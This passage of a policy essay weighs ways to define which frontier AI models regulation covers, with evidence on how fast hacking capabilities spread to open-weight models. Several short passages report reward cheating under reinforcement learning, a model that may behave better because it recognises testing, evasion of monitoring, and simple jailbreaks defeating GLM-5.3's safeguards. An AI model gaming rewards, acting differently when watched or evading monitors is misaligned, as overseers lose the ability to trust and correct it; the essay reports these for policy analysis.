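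A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. The paper gives this little weight, but it does calculate that reaching 10^24 FLOP on the 16 chips that need no monitoring would take 730 days, long enough that inspectors might find out.

The agreement allows its members to change the thresholds, but nothing raises the cap automatically when the frontier moves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a simple way out of such an agreement, in which the limit rises once the members meet a certain condition. The limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed for companies would work in much the same way. As Kaplan describes them, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

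A compute cap alone cannot halt AI progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models trained under it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into AI algorithms. Monitored training runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If these restrictions worked, they would slow the rise in what a given amount of compute can achieve, the problem that undermines every other fixed compute threshold.

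If it failed, the cap would become ineffective fairly soon. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer could reproduce the ability within the 10^24 FLOP cap in a little over four years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, that would take about two years and seven months. After just over five years at the sixfold rate, the ability would need less than 10^22 FLOP, which requires no approval.

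Whether a hybrid is a good substitute for a cap depends on the danger. A top tier makes developers investigate their strongest models, but that doesn't help if the first superintelligent model escapes control before anyone finishes testing it. Anyone who thinks this is likely has good reason to prefer a cap. Legislators could also combine the two by adding a cap above the top tier, as Anthony Aguirre does at 10^27 FLOP.

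For known hazards such as biological weapons, the cap works less well than a hazard floor. MIRI would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. That group includes the models companies worry about now. A floor would require safeguards on those models, while the cap mainly prevents new models.

The cap would also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and end America's lead, and that the political will for it does not exist yet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold below the frontier as the most cautious option but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily. Some supporters of a pause also doubt that a single threshold can last. *Toward a Global Regime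 for Compute Governance* expects new architectures and training methods to make any fixed threshold outdated quickly, and proposes letting regulators revise it quickly.

Designers of a hazard floor could still borrow from these proposals. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre adds the larger model's training compute to a distilled model's total, which the EU does not do. If a floor used compute to decide which developers must test their models, counting this way would extend the requirement to many distilled models that are cheap to train. It would work only where the developer knows or can estimate the larger model's training compute.

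### Covering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the law should define which large AI developers it covers instead of which models. Its sample text covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Unlike this sample rule, which doesn't measure models at all, California's SB 53 applies its revenue test for stricter duties only to companies that have a model above the compute threshold.

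One argument for covering companies is that rules about models go out of date. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Counting the compute is getting harder too. Post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, used to take around 1% of the total. By mid-2025, industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. Lawmakers would have to decide whether failed experiments count, whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training, and what to do about a small model whose design came from a larger, covered model. Each state could answer differently. The companies at the frontier and the amounts they spend change more slowly, and a legislator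 with no technical background can follow them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large one. A company might have a highly capable agent without secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the danger would arise only when someone used the two together.

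One argument for covering companies is that AI companies resemble banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after shipping it, so regulators can reasonably approve drugs one at a time. Amodei makes a compatible point about AI, that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards a developer puts in place and how it tests them.

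A company rule is especially convenient when one firm has many models. Suppose a developer has a flagship model, six smaller versions and an unreleased research model. A compute threshold might cover only the flagship, and the law would also have to define when an updated version counts as a new model. Under a company rule, the developer would report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in all eight. Between regular reports, it would also have to report before making any decision likely to bring a large jump in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the decision a new release or an update.

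*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a newer proposal, applies the same idea to a company's computing budget. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute between activities such as serving customers, safety work and research into new capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then shift compute away from capabilities research. Regulators would not have to decide where one model ends and another begins. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027 with a 15% cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

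Limiting the rules to large companies also has political appeal. When Anthropic's draft bill became public in October 2026 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But he said in a post that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

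A company could try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this with existing methods, such as banking law's tests of common control. Only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so such an attempt would be easy to notice.

The approach does little about a small firm with a dangerous model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, they write, regulating the largest companies might not be adequate, though it would still be necessary. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest of the problem. A second company-based rule might work while only a few other firms had such models. Restrictions on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation.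 They most firmly support a huge investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

A dangerous model could cost far less than a $1 billion trigger. In the earlier worked example, a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon cost about $2 million in compute two years after the ability first appeared, or one five-hundredth of the trigger. Legislators could not lower the trigger that far without covering a great many ordinary software firms.

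A company rule is therefore a serious alternative to the hybrid's top tier but not to its floor. It may even make a better top tier than one defined by models, because it covers stolen algorithms, internal use and combinations of models. Its weakness is that it could miss a company that reaches the frontier without spending much. As a possible remedy, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that has either trained a model above a compute threshold or spent more than a set amount. They describe such mixed triggers as a sensible intermediate step.

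They also raise a problem for hazard floors. If the rules cover a model only once someone shows that it has a dangerous ability, its developer has a reason not to look for one. Even honest companies might investigate less, and the public currently depends on them for most of what it knows about these dangers. To avoid this, a floor has to base the duty to test on something a developer can't avoid by staying ignorant, such as training compute, and it should probably use outside testers as well. That makes the floor more expensive for small firms whose models turn out to be harmless.

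### One definition kept up to date by an expert agency

In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written in August 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado asks Congress to leave the definition of frontier models to specialists at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI would define these models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, consult companies, and update the definition regularly.

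The argument is that present definitions treat similar models differently. Besides distillation, developers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely or deleting the least useful ones, and the result keeps much of the original's behavior. A capability definition would treat a large model and an equally capable small copy the same way. Maldonado calls the burden of covering harmless models a "compliance tax" and adds that including too many would blur a regime meant for exceptional cases. A single federal definition might also keep the states' definitions from diverging.

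This view has support in Europe. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that compute thresholds depart from the principle that a law should not favour one technical approach over another. They expect distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models to make compute a poor proxy for risk, and they want the EU's AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the authors alone are responsible for its views.

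An agency could build on existing definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best ones across a wide range of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly requires a model to outperform everything that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Both definitions track capabilities directly, so better algorithms do not make them outdated.

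Of the four alternatives, this one comes closest to a hybrid. How close depends on what CAISI does when Maldonado's two aims conflict. The definition is supposed to track capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to keep the category to a relatively small number of models. It can do both as long as only a few models are dangerous. If 50 models could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, CAISI would have to either cover all 50 or write a definition that leaves most of them out. The one-year definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* would leave them out as soon as they fell far enough behind.

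Congress could avoid the conflict by asking CAISI for two definitions, one for the models closest to the frontier and one for any model with a listed ability. The proposal would then be a hybrid run by an agency. If the law relied on a single definition and CAISI fell behind on updating it, the whole law would become outdated. Keeping the two definitions separate means that a hazard already on the floor's list would stay covered even if CAISI stopped updating the top tier.

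Developers can't apply a capability definition before training, so CAISI would probably also have to set a first filter. Pretraining loss might be part of that filter despite its drawbacks, since Kaplan notes that it can predict how capable a model will be after pretraining.

A better definition of the frontier would also not close the gaps Meyers and colleagues warn of, which arise when serious incidents involve models below the AI Act's top tier.

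### Where the disagreement comes down to facts

Most of the writers accept that frontier models deserve special attention and that small developers should not pay for tests they don't need. They recommend different rules largely because they disagree about what will happen.

| Disputed point | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities reach small developers faster than society's defences improve | A moving threshold or a company rule misses serious risks, and a hazard floor is worth paying for | The floor adds little, and a rule for the frontier alone may be enough |
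| Training compute still shows which models are the most capable | One compute threshold can pick out the frontier before training | Spending, loss or test results have to replace compute, including in a hybrid's top tier |
| Testers can reliably find a listed ability at a reasonable cost | A hazard floor and an agency's capability definition can both work | Company rules have an advantage, because spending is much easier to measure |
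| A rule that covers every dangerous model would still cover few harmless ones | Low thresholds are affordable | Thresholds have to rise, or most duties have to wait for a test result |
| Regulators change thresholds when the facts change | An agency's definition could work alone | Automatic formulas and lists that need no updating are safer |
| The most dangerous risks come from a company's conduct more than from any one model | A company rule should replace a top tier defined by models | Rules for models cover most of what matters |
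| A new model could do irreversible harm before anyone has tested it | A low cap is justified despite its cost | Rules that test models and respond to the results have time to work |

If abilities spread quickly, a hazard floor prevents more harm, but it also covers more developers and costs more to run. If regulators are slow to update a moving top tier, its threshold may stay fixed and act as a crude floor for a while, as the EU's has.

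Evidence can narrow most of these disagreements, but it probably won't narrow the one about irreversible harm in time. MIRI's case for a low cap depends on how much risk people should accept while nobody can tell whether the next generation of models will be catastrophic.

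## Whether dangerous capabilities spread faster than society adapts

A hazard floor is worthwhile only if a capability is still dangerous when smaller developers can produce it. That depends on how quickly the capability spreads to cheap and downloadable models, and on how quickly defenders make it less harmful. The evidence on spread is fairly good, but there is much less evidence on adaptation. It comes mostly from hacking, where a downloadable model came close to matching the restricted ones only in August 2026.

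### How fast the same ability gets cheaper to train

The earlier worked example assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year. That figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Models soon score nearly 100% on any single benchmark, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

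The researchers then relate capability to training compute F with the equation C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the training recipe. To separate k from b, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share algorithms and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

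The estimate of k, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, is weak because it comes from only twelve models. It is about 5 for the Llama family, about 4 for Llama 2, and 20 for Llama 3.1, and the researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is so much higher. Their full range runs from 1, which means no improvement, to 50. They also had too little data to check whether k is the same at every scale, so a regulator with a threshold at 10^25 FLOP can't tell from this work whether requirements fall faster there than at 10^21.

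The sixfold estimate may be too low for developers who are catching up. It describes the most capable models of each period, whose developers don't always use the most efficient recipe. When the researchers tracked the most efficient recipes instead, they got about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. They also left out distilled models, because the compute of the final training run doesn't fully explain what such models can do. That makes sense in a study of algorithms, but a small developer can combine better algorithms with distillation.

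Data on individual models also suggest a faster rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 150 for GPT-5. By then, a model of roughly GPT-5's level could be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, that would have taken just over a year. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, however, and one pair of models is weak evidence.

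### How fast it gets cheaper to use

People who misuse a model usually pay to run it, not to train it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

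The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is below fivefold a year. The steepest fall therefore comes while a regulator is still deciding whether to list the ability as a hazard.

Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact. They measured the prices companies charge, which may include a premium for being first or be set at a loss that investors cover. The rate of decline also varies a lot between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another. None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous ability, so the rates may not hold for hacking or biology.

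### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Open-weight models matter most here because a developer can't monitor users, block requests or ban accounts once it no longer controls access to the model. Several groups have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures the gap with its capability index, which applies the Rosetta Stone method. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

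Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI published its own in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Barry tested the model's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

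| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
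| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some developers tune their models to well-known tests, or that their questions have leaked into training data. If so, the shortest estimates slightly understate how far open models lag.

In its own tests, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older at every level of difficulty. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and they contain no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly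 overestimated the gap. In 2025 it measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The open model, GLM-5.2, was also cheaper. One attempt at a simulated attack cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

Models that run on a home computer are slightly further behind. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for a consumer graphics chip. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an August 2025 analysis found that models small enough for such a chip match frontier performance within a year. That analysis used general measures such as science questions and user ratings, so its finding may not hold for hacking. If it did, then by about April 2027 a home computer could run a model as good at hacking as the best model of April 2026.

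### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The model could find software flaws and build complete, working attacks on its own. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. It then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts,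 compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The ability had gone from restricted to downloadable in a little under five months.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, which is a reason for some caution about their findings. Barry's estimate is also less dramatic. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with that model.

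### What distillation contributes

Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the answers of a leading company's model, helps explain why the lag is so short. The follower pays only to query the leader's model, usually through the leader's paid service, and to train its own, because the leader has already paid for the research and failed experiments behind those answers.

Some researchers suspect, though nobody has proved, that Z.ai made GLM-5.2 partly in this way, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, thenote.app's summary of an Axios story.

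Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score even though Z.ai could not simply buy access to that model. This was a partial test of whether a company can stop a capability from spreading by withholding the model that has it, as it could if distillation were the only way to catch up. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, though the company may also have learned from other closed models. Withholding Mythos Preview seems to have gained defenders only months. That weakens the AI Futures Project's argument that a slower American frontier would also slow Chinese developers, at least in finding vulnerabilities.

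Hacking may be unusually easy for a model to learn without distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test system works, so a model can practise millions of times. Nobody can check a laboratory procedure for growing a pathogen that way, so developers who want a model with practical biological skill may depend more on distillation or specialist data. Restricting access to the best models might therefore delay them longer than it would delay developers who want a model that can hack. I know of no measurement that settles this.

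### The argument for using the delay

Toner would rather use the delay before a capability spreads than try to prevent the spread. She is responding to people who worry about AI safety, who commonly believe that enough people want to cause mass harm to make any spread of dangerous capabilities unacceptable.

Her view has some historical support. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, whereas model weights are a file that anyone can copy.

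Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For hacking, police might arrest people who sell attack tools, software companies might fix flaws, and hospitals might keep backups that let them recover within hours. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows. A hazard floor is one of those controls, so their argument is a reason to expect less of a floor over time, but not to go without one.

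### What happened with hacking

Defenders did use the five months to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

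Finding a software flaw protects users only once the fix reaches their computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Because a published fix also gives attackers a hint, defenders who find flaws faster have to deliver updates faster too, or attackers will gain part of the advantage.

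The data on actual harm are mixed. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents. But GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks by September, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. The database counts published reports, so part of the increase may come from journalists and security firms paying more attention.

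Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written by the end of the month, Lambert still largely held his view but was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive change in how the industry maintains software. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is more worried, because criminals can run an open-weight model privately and direct teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in.

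Lambert's claim about April is hard to test. GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of patching, so the lack of a disaster since August doesn't show what an April leak would have done. It could equally mean that the delay worked. Hacking ability at this level can still do harm, but it has not so far caused the collapse some people feared.

Open release also helps some defenders. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools, not just the partners of a few closed-model companies. A floor that banned publication of every model with this hacking ability would take those tools away. For hacking, a duty to test the model and give defenders a head start seems easier to justify than a ban.

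### Why biology is harder

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in days. A vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials and manufactured, and then health workers have to give it to people one at a time. AI may speed up the design of a treatment, but it does much less to speed up the slow physical steps that follow.

Attackers can get instructions from a model, but they also have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which the model cannot do for them. The most promising defences therefore act at those steps, for example by screening orders for custom DNA. Screening works well only if nearly all suppliers do it, which probably requires legislation in many countries, and five months is not long enough to pass it.

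There is little sign that biological knowledge spreads more slowly. On the practical biology test mentioned earlier, OpenAI's open-weight model nearly matched its closed one, so there was almost no delay. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some biology and chemistry tests. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards.

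These results are about knowledge, and a model that answers hard questions well may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Researchers can at least track the number of hacking attacks, but doing the same in biology would mean waiting for the kind of event the hazard floor is supposed to prevent.

### Findings that would decide the matter

For each hazard, a regulator can compare how long a dangerous capability takes to spread with how long society takes to adapt, counting both from when a developer first demonstrates it. The capability has spread when a downloadable model reaches a similar level. Society has adapted when such a model, used without safeguards, could no longer cause large-scale harm. If society adapts first, a hazard floor adds little. If the capability spreads first, people are exposed until society adapts, and safeguards on new models might reduce the harm.

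Dangerous hacking capabilities took about five months to spread, and society is still adapting to them. A fixed hazard floor would look unnecessary if, by late 2027, the best open-weight models rarely found usable flaws in up-to-date critical software, updates reached users before attackers could use the published fixes to develop attacks, and serious breaches had not risen above their earlier trend. It would look necessary if investigators traced serious attacks to open-weight models and found that attackers switched to each new model as it came out. The switching matters because safeguards on new models don't stop attackers for whom GLM-5.3 is good enough.

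For biology, the most useful evidence would come from controlled studies, using harmless organisms, that compare novices using an open-weight model without safeguards with novices using a search engine. The case for a floor would be weak for now if the model users did no better in the laboratory, but strong if they did clearly better while DNA screening was still patchy. Until then, a floor is easier to justify for biology than for hacking because biological defences develop slowly, even though the evidence of actual harm is weaker.

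Even a necessary floor can achieve little when some developers are outside its reach. A law covering only American developers would not have stopped Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing GLM-5.3. The EU can regulate models that companies offer on its market, but it cannot remove copies from the internet. Regulators should therefore record which developer first publishes each listed ability. If those developers are usually outside the floor's reach, money spent on faster updates and DNA screening will probably prevent more harm than stricter duties on developers already covered.

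## Whether compute and tests can put a model in the right tier

Even when a law applies to a developer, someone has to decide which tier its model belongs in. They may leave a model out of a tier where it belongs, or include one that doesn't belong. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's science service, warns that the first error leaves serious dangers unaddressed and the second burdens developers, especially small ones.

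| Tier | A model it misses | A model it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | A record-breaking model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, under a threshold of 10^26 | A wastefully trained model that used more than 10^26 FLOP but is well behind the leaders |
| Hazard floor | A model that can help make a weapon, if its testers fail to bring the ability out | A model that answers hard biology questions but gives a novice in a laboratory no real help |

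The top tier's errors come mostly from relying on compute, and the floor's come mostly from the limits of testing.

### Frontier models under the compute threshold

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* covers Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. This is the best evidence so far that a compute threshold can miss the frontier. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving a stage of training out of the count.

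Outsiders' estimates had mostly been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on LessWrong, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov now considers a figure about four times lower, roughly 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Part of that revision concerns how precisely the chips store numbers. Older chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and on NVIDIA's Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4. An outsider who counts the chips correctly but guesses the wrong format will therefore misjudge the total number of operations. If a threshold counts all operations alike, two developers using different formats will also have different totals for the same chip time.

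Nesov still thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and training methods have since become about three times as efficient, an equally capable new model would need about 10^26. On that guess, the threshold in the American state laws would still narrowly cover the strongest models.

According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Kaplan argued that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, even with no limits on its internal research. A company still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments and producing training data, but much of that compute does not count toward any one model's total.

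A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the EU uses, works better. Anthropic has not said that any of its leading models used less than that, and Nesov's lower guess for the Opus 4 models is more than seven times that amount. The models this threshold misses are more likely to come from efficient followers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 came close to matching GPT-5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a 10^25 threshold for large developers since June 2026. That would correct the error at the frontier, but it would also cover more of those developers' weaker models.

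### Why compute and capability come apart

Compute has become a poor guide to capability, partly because of better algorithms and partly because of reinforcement learning. After pretraining, the developer gives the model problems to solve and rewards good answers, and the model learns to reason at length, check its work and try again. A fairly small amount of this extra training can add a lot of ability. The model then uses more compute on every question it answers, and training thresholds don't include that compute.

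凤凰网 gives figures from the two leading companies that show how large the effect is. Lower loss is better. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
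| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Anthropic's best models improved by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, according to a company document quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. The gain from reasoning was therefore larger than a year of progress at that rate.

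The pattern extends beyond these two companies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public index rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

A larger training run can also bring little improvement in capability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements. Ranking those models by the size of their training runs would have put Grok 4 too high.

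### Measuring the frontier by loss or by capability

Pretraining loss would account for better algorithms, since it measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

The relation between loss and capability is also unstable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. 凤凰网 reports that the capability index has not sped up to the same degree. A regulator who had worked out in 2025 what capability a given loss implied would have had to redo that work a year later.

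In practice, a legal limit would also require testing all companies' models on the same text, which no company had trained on. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, and its figures are on a quite different scale from Anthropic's.

Kaplan has two further objections, according to 凤凰网. Companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how fast the model learns near the end of pretraining. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't buy a model for its loss. A limit on loss might also push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to cheat if the reward is badly designed.

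Anthropic offers some evidence for that second worry. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the misbehavior score fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because the differences are small, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it sells large pretrained models.

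Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability score for the finished model, similar to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Companies would also track whether a model can evade monitoring, how much it speeds up AI research, and how much of that research people still direct. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models.

Counting unreleased models can raise a frontier-indexed threshold enough to change which models it covers. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's index, while an unreleased internal model from November scored 186.3. Suppose the top tier covers every model within 14 points of the best one, or about a year's progress at the older trend. If the regulator counts only released models, the tier starts at 165.4 and includes Fable 5, which scored 169.9. If internal models also count, the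 tier starts at 172.3 and excludes Fable 5, even though Fable 5 itself hasn't changed.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no index of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. A margin of fourteen points could therefore be wide in one year and narrow in another. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly avoids this problem by measuring the gap in time, because a regulator then only has to find out when the best models first reached a given level.

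Training compute can be estimated before a run starts, loss can be measured partway through, and capability scores are available only at the end. A regulator could use all three in that order, assigning the model a provisional tier and revising it as better evidence comes in. The compute threshold would have to be low, because a developer below it might never report the later measurements.

### Scoring models on a basket of benchmarks

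The EU's top tier legally depends on comparison with the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how to make that comparison by combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score.

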